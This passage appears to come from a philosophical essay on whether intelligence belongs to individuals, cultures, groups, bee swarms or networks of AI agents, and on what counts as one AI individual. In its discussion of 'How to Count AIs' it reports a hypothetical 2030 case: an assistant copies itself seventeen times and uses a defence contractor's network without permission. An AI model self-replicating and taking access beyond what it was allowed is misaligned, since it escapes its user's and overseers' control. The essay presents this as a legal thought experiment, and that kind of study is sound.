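*Extended Intelligence* rejects this division between a person's ability and its preconditions. Barack and Jaegle's argument has five steps:

1. Intelligence is a disposition to perform tasks, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck.
2. If something has a disposition, there must be conditions in which it would show it, given what it is actually like.
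3. So nothing can have a disposition that its own make-up prevents it from showing. Barack and Jaegle call such an impossible thing an "autofink". If a candidate turns out to be one, it lacks the disposition or is only part of the system that has it.
4. An agent cannot perform tasks without suitable surroundings.
5. So intelligence belongs to the agent together with the relevant parts of its context.

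Barack and Jaegle think an intelligent person is like one part of an electric circuit. A battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb together, but no one or two of them can, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to all three. They imagine three men with Alzheimer's disease. Notto finds his way around Manhattan with a notebook. Otto has no notebook but eventually reaches the museum because the city's streets form a grid. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can only wander at random. The men's brains are much alike, but only the two in Manhattan can find their way, so on this view the notebook and the grid are part of what navigates.

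Barack and Jaegle raise a serious objection to their own view. A plant is disposed to produce oxygen and needs carbon dioxide to do it, but carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Perhaps a notebook is likewise something Notto needs but not part of what is intelligent. They reply that a feature of the surroundings belongs to the system only if it is specific to one type of task. Oxygen doesn't count because people need it for everything they do, but the street grid can count because it helps only with finding one's way.

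This reply has awkward results. The rule seems to leave out language, which helps with nearly every human task, although Barack and Jaegle name language as part of the human context. It may also make carbon dioxide part of the plant's system after all, because carbon dioxide is fairly specific to making oxygen. They accept that their conditions won't settle every case. It is simpler to say that Otto has a limited ability to navigate, which he can use only in places with a regular layout. The ability then still belongs to Otto, and his performance still depends on his surroundings, as they argue.

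They also compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Old Stone Age, with George, who presses buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces far better tools, but Fred mastered a much harder craft. Barack and Jaegle doubt we can conclude that Fred would do better if both had grown up in George's world, because some of what made him successful, such as his willingness to obey a master for years, might not help him there. Their doubt is reasonable, but one could still find out by raising both in the same place. Researchers have tried a version of this experiment with apes.

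### Apes in human homes

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son Donald. At first Gua did better than Donald on several tasks, such as responding to spoken requests, but she never began to talk, and Donald started to copy her barks. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another chimpanzee, Viki, from infancy. Viki copied household activities, but after years of speech training she could say only about four words, including "mama" and "cup".

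Viki's failure to talk is weak evidence about her intelligence, because chimpanzees have poor control over their voices. In 1966, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching the chimpanzee Washoe to sign instead. She learned more than a hundred signs, though critics doubted that she combined them into sentences. Kanzi, the bonobo who communicated with symbols, did even better at understanding speech. When he was eight, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, and he carried out 72 per cent correctly, compared with 66 per cent for a two-year-old girl.

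Apes can acquire some abilities from human culture. In a 1993 experiment by Michael Tomasello and colleagues, apes raised among people copied new actions with objects about as well as young children, while apes raised by their mothers did much worse. But no home-raised ape has learned to read a book or run a shop, as many ordinary children do. The studies involved very few apes, and none had exactly the upbringing of a human child. Even so, the boy Donald and the chimpanzee Gua shared a home, and the remaining differences in their upbringing probably don't explain why only Donald learned to talk, so something in the individual human child must be necessary.

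These results fit both Heyes's proposal and Henrich's. Clarke and Heyes suggest that children may outlearn chimpanzees because they have stronger general learning mechanisms and grow up immersed in culture. A modest difference in learning ability could then have very large effects, because each thing a child learns makes the next easier to learn.

### Why neither brain nor culture has a fixed share

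The evidence falls into four cases.

| | With accumulated human culture | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Learns a language and a trade, and often reading and mathematics | Largely unknown |
| Ape brain | Learns some symbols and copies people more, but falls far short of a typical adult human | Uses simple tools and has some local traditions |

There is no known example of a person without a culture, and no one could ethically create one by experiment. Deaf children whose families don't sign often invent their own gestures, which suggests that people can begin to form a language without being taught, but these children still grow up among people who use clothes and tools. Burke and Wills aren't an example either, since they had a culture.

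Suppose that brain and culture work together, so that an ape scores 1 without human culture and 2 with it, while a human scores 2 without it and 20 with it. If we start with the ape without culture and add a human brain first, the brain adds 1 point and culture then adds 18. If we add culture first, it adds 1 point and the brain adds 18. Culture therefore accounts for about 95 per cent of the gain or about 5 per cent, depending only on the order.

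Nobody can say what share of human intelligence belongs to culture. The biologist Richard Lewontin illustrated the general problem in 1974 with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks, but if one lays bricks while the other mixes mortar, we can't divide the wall between them. Some narrower questions do have answers. Donald and Gua had much the same home, so the difference between their abilities was mainly due to their brains. If two human populations have members with equal natural abilities, as Henrich assumes, then the difference between their toolkits has some other cause, such as culture or environment. Brains and culture may also have changed each other over time. According to *Animal and human innovation*, Muthukrishna and Henrich hold that the large human brain is partly a result of feedback between social life and culture.

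When people call humans intelligent, they may therefore have any of three abilities in mind:

- **What a member can do untaught.** For humans, this is probably not very impressive, though it is also the hardest ability to test.
- **What a member can learn when taught.** A healthy baby adopted into almost any society grows up speaking its language and can learn its ordinary trades. This breadth belongs to typical members of the species, and few other facts support a claim about individual general intelligence so well.
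- **What a society can do.** *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture* notes that no single person can make or handle the entire toolkit of a modern state.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and by that definition the second ability matters most. A society's achievements are weaker evidence, because a group of narrow learners could achieve a great deal if each mastered a different trade.

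### The cultural objection to comparing AI with individuals

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) use the cultural argument against claims that AI is about to surpass human intelligence. They observe that these claims rest on whether a machine can write an essay, pass an exam or diagnose a disease as well as one person can. But they argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and that no scientist or artist works alone. They conclude that it is a category error to compare AI and human intelligence as if they were competing on the same terms. Their article appeared in February 2026, the same month that a comment in *Nature* made the opposite case by comparing language models with individual people.

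A machine that beats a doctor at diagnosis has not surpassed medicine, which is the work of millions of people over centuries. This matters whenever someone moves from "better than a person" to "better than humanity". It is still fair to compare the machine with the doctor, because she also depends on that shared work, and an exam measures what she can do with what others have taught her.

AI models also learn from culture. Developers train language models on text that vast numbers of people wrote, so a model starts with a large part of what earlier generations worked out. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger reply that this text represents a narrow slice of humanity, since about 80 per cent of online content is in ten of the more than 7,000 languages spoken worldwide. That is a good reason not to treat a model as a stand-in for human culture as a whole, but it gives little reason to rank the model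 below an individual, because hardly anyone can read ten languages.

Their claim that AI systems process information "in isolation" is also too strong. Developers already have AI agents divide up work and exchange messages, and people use models while working with colleagues. Such a group may or may not count as a thinker, but AI systems don't have to work in isolation. Barack and Jaegle apply their theory to both AI systems and people, and hold that both are intelligent only in a context that includes culture.

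Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's other arguments, about bodies, emotions and moral responsibility, don't depend on intelligence being collective. Learning efficiency may be a better basis for their doubts. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that developers use to train a language model, and on Chollet's definition this difference counts in the child's favour even if the model passes more exams.

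## When a group counts as one thinker

People who share a culture can build on each other's work for centuries without forming a single thinker. Someone who improves a fishing net may never meet the person who invented it. We can attribute intelligence to a group only if its members affect one another's work and something combines their contributions into one result that the group acts on. Honeybees do this without a leader, and biologists have worked out most of the steps.

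### How a honeybee swarm chooses a home

In late spring or early summer, a strong colony of honeybees divides. The old queen and about half the workers leave the hive, cluster on a branch and look for a new home, usually in a hollow tree. *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (Seeley, Visscher and Passino, 2006) describes how a swarm of up to 10,000 bees chooses one. Several hundred scouts search the area and find a dozen or more cavities, while the other bees keep still and save energy.

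A scout that has found a cavity returns and dances on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward while waggling her body, circles back and starts again. The angle of the run shows the direction of the site, and its duration shows the distance. A scout may perform 100 or more circuits for an excellent site but only about a dozen for a mediocre one, so the better site attracts more visitors.

After each trip back to her site, a scout shortens her dance by about 15 circuits. A bee that starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315, while one that starts with 30 performs 30 + 15 = 45. The better site gets seven times as many circuits, although its first dance was only three times as long. Every scout eventually stops, so support for a poor site fades even if none of its scouts sees a better one.

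When a swarm of bees chooses a site, it in effect compares the options, although hardly any individual bee does. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most bees never visit any site, and most of those that do visit only one. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* likewise concludes that comparisons by individual insects play little role in such choices. A bee that follows a dance inspects the site herself and dances for it only if she also finds it good enough, so one scout's mistake is unlikely to spread.

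Scouts also interfere with their rivals. A scout can butt a dancer with her head while making a short buzz, and a dancer that receives enough of these stop signals quits dancing. In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012), Seeley and five colleagues offered two swarms a pair of identical nest boxes and marked each scout with a colour for the box she had visited. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and 24 from scouts of their own.

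The signals matter most when two sites are equally good and the swarm might never settle on one. Let x and y be the shares of scouts committed to each site, and u the share committed to neither. For two equal sites, the model in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* reduces to

dx/dt = γu − αx + ρux − βxy,

dy/dt = γu − αy + ρuy − βxy.

Here γ is the rate at which scouts discover a site for themselves, α the rate at which they abandon it, ρ the strength of recruitment and β the strength of the stop signals. Both sites lose the same number of scouts to stop signals, βxy, so the signals don't directly favour either. But the scouts they release become available for recruitment, and the site with more dancers recruits more of them. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

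d(x − y)/dt = (ρu − α)(x − y),

so a lead grows only if ρu is greater than α. Without stop signals, the two sites reach a balance in which ρu is less than α. Any lead then shrinks and the swarm stays divided. Strong enough stop signals raise u until ρu exceeds α (provided that ρ itself is larger than α), and a small accidental lead then grows until one site wins.

The choice ends when enough scouts, usually 10 to 20, are at one site together. They return to the cluster and make a piping sound, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested this by putting five identical boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out and no single box filled up quickly. The four swarms they tested took an average of 442 minutes to leave, compared with 196 minutes when there was one box. The scouts don't have to agree before the preparations begin, but a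 swarm that takes off while they are strongly divided can't fly away and has to settle again.

The method works well. In five trials with one excellent box and four mediocre ones, swarms chose the excellent box four times, although their scouts never found it first. Swarms choosing at random would do that well less than 1 per cent of the time.

A group can count as one thinker without being generally intelligent. A bee swarm can reasonably be called one decision-maker, because its members' reports combine into a choice they all act on, but this process solves only one type of problem. Colonies also use dances and stop signals to direct bees to food, but the list of tasks is still short.

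### Accuracy from numbers

A vote is a simpler way to combine judgments. Suppose three judges each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, and the probability of this is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

So the group is right 78.4 per cent of the time, although none of its members is right more than 70 per cent of the time. With five such judges the figure is 83.7 per cent, and with eleven it is 92.2 per cent. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785.

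The gain depends on the judges making independent errors. If all three rely on the same mistaken witness whenever they are wrong, they always err together, and the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. If they copy a single opinion in half the cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right 74.2 per cent of the time, halfway between the results for full copying and full independence. Copies of one AI model probably share many errors, so a vote among them may add little.

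Voting also makes a group less accurate than its individual members if they are usually wrong. Three independent judges who are each right 40 per cent of the time reach a correct majority only 35.2 per cent of the time. The bees inspect a site before dancing for it, which helps keep their errors independent, but this wouldn't help if most bees preferred bad sites.

A vote makes a group more accurate at questions its members can already attempt, but it doesn't widen the range of tasks the group can do. A division of labour does widen that range, as when a welder and a bookkeeper fill an order together, but it usually makes errors more likely. If four workers each do a different part of a job, each gets their part right 95 per cent of the time, and nobody checks the others' work, the whole job is right only 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴).

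### When majorities contradict themselves

Another problem is that a group's answers to connected questions may not fit together. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, gives the standard example. Three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The law makes him liable if he had a duty not to do something and did it. The judges might vote as follows.

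| | He had the duty | He did it | He is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. Yet different majorities hold that the defendant had the duty, that he did the forbidden thing, and that he isn't liable, although the law makes him liable if the first two claims are true. If the court were a person, we would say it had made a logical mistake.

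List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that other voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. Consider a procedure that meets three conditions:

- It works for any consistent set of judgments that the members might hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats every proposition in the same way.

No such procedure can guarantee that a group's judgments on such logically connected questions will be complete and consistent. List and Pettit mention appointment committees, prize committees and trusts as real groups that face these questions.

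A court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, but this breaks the third condition because it treats the conclusion differently from the premises. The court then finds the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't. With a third requirement, such as that the breach caused harm, the court can find him liable even when all three judges think he isn't. This happens if each judge rejects a different requirement, because every requirement then passes by two votes to one.

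This makes the group consistent, but not always more accurate. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the defendant is liable, voting on the premises gives the right verdict 61 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion 49 per cent. If he had the duty but didn't do the forbidden thing, voting on the premises clears him 83 per cent of the time, and voting on the conclusion 89 per cent. Which procedure a court should use therefore depends partly on whether it is worse to clear a liable defendant or to hold the wrong one liable.

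List and Pettit developed the idea into a theory in their book *Group Agency* (2011). For them, an agent has states that represent how things are and states that motivate it, such as goals, and it can act on both. A group agent is a group organised so that it has these states and acts on them as a unit. It must also be rational to a reasonable degree, with beliefs that respond to evidence, fit with one another and guide its actions. The members' attitudes together determine the group's attitudes, but the group's view on a particular question needn't match what most members think.

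A firm with accounts, a board and a strategy can meet these conditions, but a crowd at a bus stop doesn't, even if everyone in it wants the bus to come. A honeybee swarm meets them in a modest way, since the number of scouts at each site represents its quality, the swarm's goal is to find a good home, and it flies to the chosen site. A group could meet the conditions and still be stupid, because they are about how it is organised.

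### Whether some groups are good at everything

If groups can think, some may be better than others at many tasks, as some people are. Anita Woolley and colleagues tested this in a 2010 article in *Science*. In one study, 40 groups of three people worked together on tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and dividing up limited resources. In another, 152 groups of two to five people did a similar set of tasks. The two studies had 699 participants. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in the smaller study and 44 per cent in the larger. Woolley and colleagues called this factor *c*, for collective intelligence.

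They also reported that *c* had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence score, which therefore accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in *c*. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and if a few people didn't dominate the conversation. In the smaller study, *c* also predicted how well a group later played draughts against a computer much better than the members' intelligence scores did.

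As with animal *g*, the 43 per cent figure looks impressive partly because there were few tasks. The average correlation between tasks in the smaller study was only 0.28.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed these studies and several others in 2017 and found little support for a general factor. One of their concerns was that some groups may not have tried. If abilities at different tasks were unrelated, but one group in ten made so little effort that it scored two standard deviations lower on everything, scores on the tasks would still correlate at about 0.26, almost as much as in the smaller study.

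In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies with 312 people that contradicted the claim about members' intelligence. Individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, and neither the number of women nor turn-taking had the predicted effect. When they modelled the common factor, individual IQ explained all of it.

The most substantial reply came from Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, in 2021. They pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, again found a common factor, and concluded that how a group worked together predicted *c* better than its members' skill did. Bates and Gupta had only 312 people, who make at most 156 groups. The pooled evidence makes it hard to believe that members' IQ explains everything. But a larger sample doesn't remove the problem of effort, because groups that aren't trying will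 also collaborate badly.

Even a well-established *c* would not show that groups think as units. Suppose people work alone, and a researcher randomly sorts them into groups of three and averages each group's scores. If individuals' scores on two tasks correlate at 0.28, the group averages will also correlate at 0.28, because averaging reduces the variance of scores on each task and the covariance between tasks by the same proportion. The researcher would find a *c* even though the members of each group had never met. To find out what a group adds, researchers have to compare people working together with the same or similar people working separately. Like *g*, which describes only differences between individuals, *c* describes only differences between groups.

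### Species and lineages as candidates

Most species are not group agents. Leafcutter ants, for example, live in many separate colonies. Humans come closer, because trade and communication connect most people now alive, but humanity as a whole has no settled way of forming beliefs or adopting plans. When humans eradicated smallpox, the World Health Organization and national governments adopted the plans and carried them out. These institutions are group agents made up of humans, but their success doesn't make the whole species a group agent.

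An alien race might be different if all its members took part in a procedure that settled what the race believed and wanted, and sent the envoy to Earth through that procedure. The envoy would then express a group agent's view when it announced the race's position on a treaty, but would show only its own ability when it repaired a tractor. The race could be a group agent even if its envoy were foolish, and a brilliant envoy could come from a race with no common opinions.

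An evolving lineage, meaning a population and its descendants over many generations, is a harder case. Schull thought that a species could be intelligent because its evolution resembles learning, and Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry develop a similar comparison in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). Part of the resemblance is exact. Suppose that 10 per cent of a population that reproduces by cloning carry a gene that doubles their number of offspring. In the next generation, their share is

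(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.18.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a patient has a disease, then sees a test result that is twice as likely if the patient has it as if they don't. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, uses the same calculation and gives the same answer, 18 per cent. A lineage's genes therefore store information about what has worked, much as a person's beliefs do.

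The lineage's goals are harder to find. Trees grow tall because a tree that is shorter than its neighbours gets less light. If all of them stayed short, they would get the same light and grow less wood. A lineage that acted to preserve itself would presumably keep its trees short, but natural selection favours whichever trees leave more offspring, even if this makes the whole population worse off. People also have impulses that harm them, as a defender of intelligent lineages can reply, but people can sometimes notice the harm and change their plans, and a lineage has no comparable way to do so.

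Lineages have together solved a very wide range of problems, but different lineages solved different ones. Bats evolved echolocation, and some Antarctic fish evolved proteins that keep their blood from freezing. Crediting "evolution" with both is a composite claim, like crediting humanity with every human skill. A single lineage would also score poorly on Chollet's definition, because it may need thousands of generations and many deaths to acquire one new skill. Lineages are better described as adapting, in Wang's sense, than as group agents with general intelligence.

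### General intelligence in a collection of AI agents

Some AI researchers think that general intelligence could first appear in a collection of AI agents, none of which is general. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this "patchwork AGI". They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do any task humans routinely do. In their example, an agent that has to write a financial report asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses them. It then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

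Their argument for expecting this is mainly economic. Running the most capable model for every task is expensive, so businesses will often use cheaper, more specialised agents. Standard ways of exchanging messages make it easier for agents to find the right specialist and pass work to it. As more agents join, the network can do more, and it might become general without anyone intending it or noticing right away. This is a plausible reason to expect large networks of specialists, but a weaker reason to expect such a network to become general before any single model does, because developers are also making individual models broader.

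Some of their evidence about individual agents is already out of date. They mention that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In May 2026, METR, which makes these measurements, gave a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Long software tasks don't test breadth, but the gap between what single agents can do and what a network would have to do has probably narrowed.

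Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising patchwork AGI by whether a network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across enough areas of thought. This test treats general intelligence as collective, not just composite, but it doesn't show whether the network can learn. If an order calls for a trade that none of the hundred robots knows, a family that can't learn new skills will fail, however well the robots cooperate. A family that can retrain one of its members is more like a general learner.

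They also allow the network to give narrow tasks to human experts and still count as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, as long as the AI agents set the goals and coordinate the work. They acknowledge that human participation could make the idea trivial. A network that could hire any human for any task would do everything humans can do, but much of its breadth would come from the people.

Their proposal also describes what has the intelligence in two different ways. They say that agents could form group agents, as people do in corporations, but they also call AGI a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents. An economy can supply almost anything without having beliefs or plans of its own. If the patchwork is an economy, its general ability may belong to a collection of agents rather than to one thinker.

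Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and hold that intelligence is already social. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. The system, they write, was "functionally more intelligent than he was". The example shows that a system can do something its members don't understand. But the scribe could presumably also cook, haggle and tell stories, which the accounting system couldn't, so his intelligence was probably more general.

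They also cite their own research on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced something like a debate between several points of view, and encouraging this improved their accuracy on hard problems. This supports the idea that disagreement helps reasoning, but it is weaker support for the idea that more powerful AI needs many agents, because a single model gained some of the benefits of a group by itself.

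Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, discuss a later stage, in which agents are already generally intelligent, each roughly equal to a median human on most cognitive tasks. They ask whether many such agents could together form an artificial superintelligence. To qualify, the system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The superintelligence would be collective, but each member would have been generally intelligent from the start.

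Genewein and colleagues report that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, because the "specialists" are one general model with different instructions. The gains often come from doing many things at once, and how much such similar agents can benefit from working together remains an open question for Genewein and colleagues. Current collectives therefore provide little evidence for patchwork AGI, in which narrow agents combine into a general one, since few of them consist of narrow agents.

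The network scientist Petter Holme doubts the comparison with human society that much of this thinking rests on. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a reply to a *Science* essay by Evans and his colleagues, he points out that groups can also make themselves stupid. If these effects now cancel out the benefits of working together, AI agents that have learned from human knowledge might not get much further than people have. He cites diminishing returns in academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't reliably grow with the number of people.

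Diminishing returns don't establish that science has become collectively stupid, because the easier discoveries may have come first. Holme says that nobody knows whether the pessimistic account is true and that researchers should find out without relying on analogies. The arithmetic supports his caution, because adding agents that share errors or hand over unchecked work can leave a group no more accurate than one member, or less accurate.

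In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a formal test for whether a group acts as one agent. They build a detailed model of the members and a simpler model in which the group is a single agent with its own goal. They then change the detailed model, for example by altering what a member wants, make the corresponding change in the simpler one, and check whether both predict the same behaviour. If they do, it makes sense to treat the group as an agent. Unlike List and Pettit's account, this test depends only on whether treating the group as a rational agent predicts what it does, not on how the group forms beliefs.

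One example from Jørgensen and colleagues is a common type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses the action that the critic predicts will earn the most reward, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither part aims at reward. The researchers prove that in a simple one-step case the pair still behaves like a single agent that maximises reward, so a group can have a goal that none of its members has.

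They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences, tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent, and compared their errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original outcome.

| How each country decides | Error when each country counts as one agent | Baseline error | Improvement |
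|---|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the effect of their votes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The citizens were the same sort of people in every case, so whether a country behaved like an agent depended on how it combined their preferences. The simulation was deliberately simple, and the failure with random choice may partly reflect the difficulty of training the predictor. Still, the result illustrates that even a complete list of a group's members isn't enough to determine whether the group is an agent.

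The test measures agency, not intelligence. An incompetent committee could pass it if its mistakes were as predictable as those of one incompetent person, and a network of AI agents could fail it while doing every task that humans do. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a group isn't an agent in any interesting sense if its members follow rules that would stay the same however the rest of the system changed. A simple thermostat follows such a rule, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the air. If the hundred robots pass orders to one another by equally fixed rules, they may do most of the work a small town needs without forming an agent.

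## What counts as one individual among AI models and robots

So far, each body in the family of a hundred robots has counted as one member. But the robots started as copies of one program, and a programmer might say the factory made one mind and put it in a hundred places. The best member can do only one trade if each body is an individual, but a hundred if the whole family is one individual, in which case the best-member and composite readings give the same result.

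*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a similar problem in law. In its story, set in 2030, a user asks an AI assistant to speed up an internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, the copies work with other companies' AIs, and the user's home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent, because they start out identical, or as 18, because each has its own task and memory.

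### The candidates

A large language model is a program that produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training it. Many computers can run the same weights at once, so one model can take part in a vast number of conversations. "The AI" could therefore mean several things.

| Candidate | What it consists of | Difficulty |
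|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | The numbers that training produced | They do nothing until a computer runs them |
| A named version | Whatever a company offers under one name | The company may use several models under that name |
| The model with its tools and memory | The weights plus the software and notes around them | Its abilities can change when the software does |
| An instance | One running copy | One machine may serve many users, and one user many machines |
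| One conversation | An exchange with a user, whatever computers run it | A different model can take over halfway through |
| A robot body | One machine, whatever program it runs | The owner can replace the program overnight |
| A fleet that shares what it learns | All the robots that pool their learning | Some robots may lose contact with the rest |

*This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions two further possibilities for what counts as one individual: a lineage of successive models, and a character that many models or instances might express. There are far fewer options for people, because a person's body, brain and memories normally stay together. *The Artificial Self* points out that AIs can be copied perfectly, run in parallel and merged imperfectly.

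### Whether a conversation is an individual

*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, makes the most detailed case for treating conversations as individuals. Chalmers avoids the question of whether language models really think by speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense when we assume it has the belief. He admits that this is a low bar. He says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat also meets it (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

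Chalmers rejects the model itself as the individual because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. He also rejects a particular piece of hardware, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine handles many conversations at once. A "virtual instance", meaning the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware, avoids these problems. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares it to an online shopping basket, which is real and lasting even though no single computer holds it. But if the company switches models partway through the conversation, the virtual instance ends, although the user seems to be talking to the same thing. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from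 the one before.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) defend the virtual instance instead. They point out that the written transcript is only part of what connects one word to the next. As a model processes each word, it stores some intermediate results and uses them to produce later words. In one experiment, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the new line, which ended with "starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received those two words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit".

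Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches from one model to another probably involves two minds, one after the other. Moving the conversation to another computer matters less, because the same model can use the transcript to recreate nearly the same internal results it stores as it runs. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had argued that a model's successive steps are too loosely connected for anything to persist through a conversation, so the user's lasting partner is an illusion. The stored results weaken his argument because they include something like beliefs and intentions.

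Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that a mind might be a persona, a stable character that the model adopts. They tested this with an open model, Qwen 3 32B, in a conversation that had led it to speak as a conscious being. When asked ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they shifted the stored results from its earlier replies towards its usual assistant character, it called itself a "language model" every time. The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that a persona has a definite basis inside the model. It doesn't show that a change of persona creates a new individual, since the new persona still has access to everything that went before. People can also change greatly in character without becoming someone else.

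The choice of individual matters less for general intelligence than for beliefs and aims. Two new conversations with the same model, in the same set-up, start with the same abilities, and what a user teaches the model in one normally stays there. The choice matters more for definitions of intelligence that depend on learning. If the individual is the model, it learned French during training. If the individual is a conversation, it knew French from the start, much as a frog's skill at catching flies is inborn, and only what happens after the first message counts as its own learning. Chollet's measure of learning efficiency would therefore count different amounts of experience in the two cases.

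Arbel and colleagues want to identify individual AIs for a different purpose, which is to deter them with legal penalties. A penalty can deter an AI only if it falls on something with reasonably stable goals, and they don't think that goals reliably belong to one model, instance or thread. They propose that the law create companies that humans own and AIs run. They expect each company to come to pursue consistent goals in order to protect its money and computing power. Even if fines would deter such a company, it might be the wrong unit for an intelligence test.

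### The robot family before and after training

Suppose for now that each robot body counts as one member, and that all hundred robots leave the factory with identical bodies and programs. Testing one of them that day would show what all of them can do, whereas even 59 successful aliens would leave some doubt about the rest of their race.

One robot is not the same as one attempt, however. Many AI programs make partly random choices, so a robot may fail a task today and pass it tomorrow. If each robot has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the hundred passes is

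1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994.

The family would almost certainly produce a success, but the robot that succeeded would be no more able than the others. Under the best-member reading, we would mistake its luck for talent. To estimate the success rate per attempt, the company could have a hundred new robots try once each, or it could have one robot try a hundred times, restoring its original program after every attempt. Both methods give the same expected result, so freshly copied programs, unlike most people, are ergodic in Molenaar's sense.

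The two robots began as the same program in the same kind of body, but after a year of separate work they have different skills. A test of the welder no longer shows what the bookkeeper can do, though it still shows that the bookkeeper could have learned to weld if the factory had sent it to the welding shop. It is less certain that the bookkeeper could learn to weld now, because training an AI system on one task can damage what it learned earlier and may also make it slower to learn something new. The company would have to give it welding lessons to find out.

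The company might keep a copy of the original program and install it in the bookkeeping robot. The robot could then certainly learn to weld, but it could no longer keep accounts. If the individual is the body, it has changed trades, but if it is the trained program, the company has replaced one individual with another.

Now suppose that the robots share all their learning. There are at least three ways to arrange this, and they differ in which robots have the new abilities:

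- Every night the factory combines what the robots have learned into one program and installs it in all of them. If the merger works well, each robot can do all hundred trades, even with its radio switched off.
- Each robot keeps its own program but can ask the others for help. The welder can then produce a set of accounts, but only while it is in contact with the bookkeeper.
- One central computer controls every body. Without it none of the robots can do anything, so the most natural individual is the computer together with the bodies it controls.

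Disconnecting one robot and giving it several kinds of work would distinguish these cases. An observer who only watched the connected robots do their jobs might see no difference.

Sharing also makes the robots' measured learning speed depend on whether one robot or the whole fleet counts as the learner. With nightly merging, a single robot may acquire a hundred trades in a year, which no human could do. But the program it runs has drawn on a hundred robot-years of practice, so the fleet needed a year of practice for each trade, and a human apprentice might do as well.

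The next table shows what we can learn about the other robots from a well-run set of tests on one, assuming all have the same body and the shared version uses nightly merging.

| Claim about the other robots | Before training | After separate trades | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can do what this one can do now | yes | no | yes |
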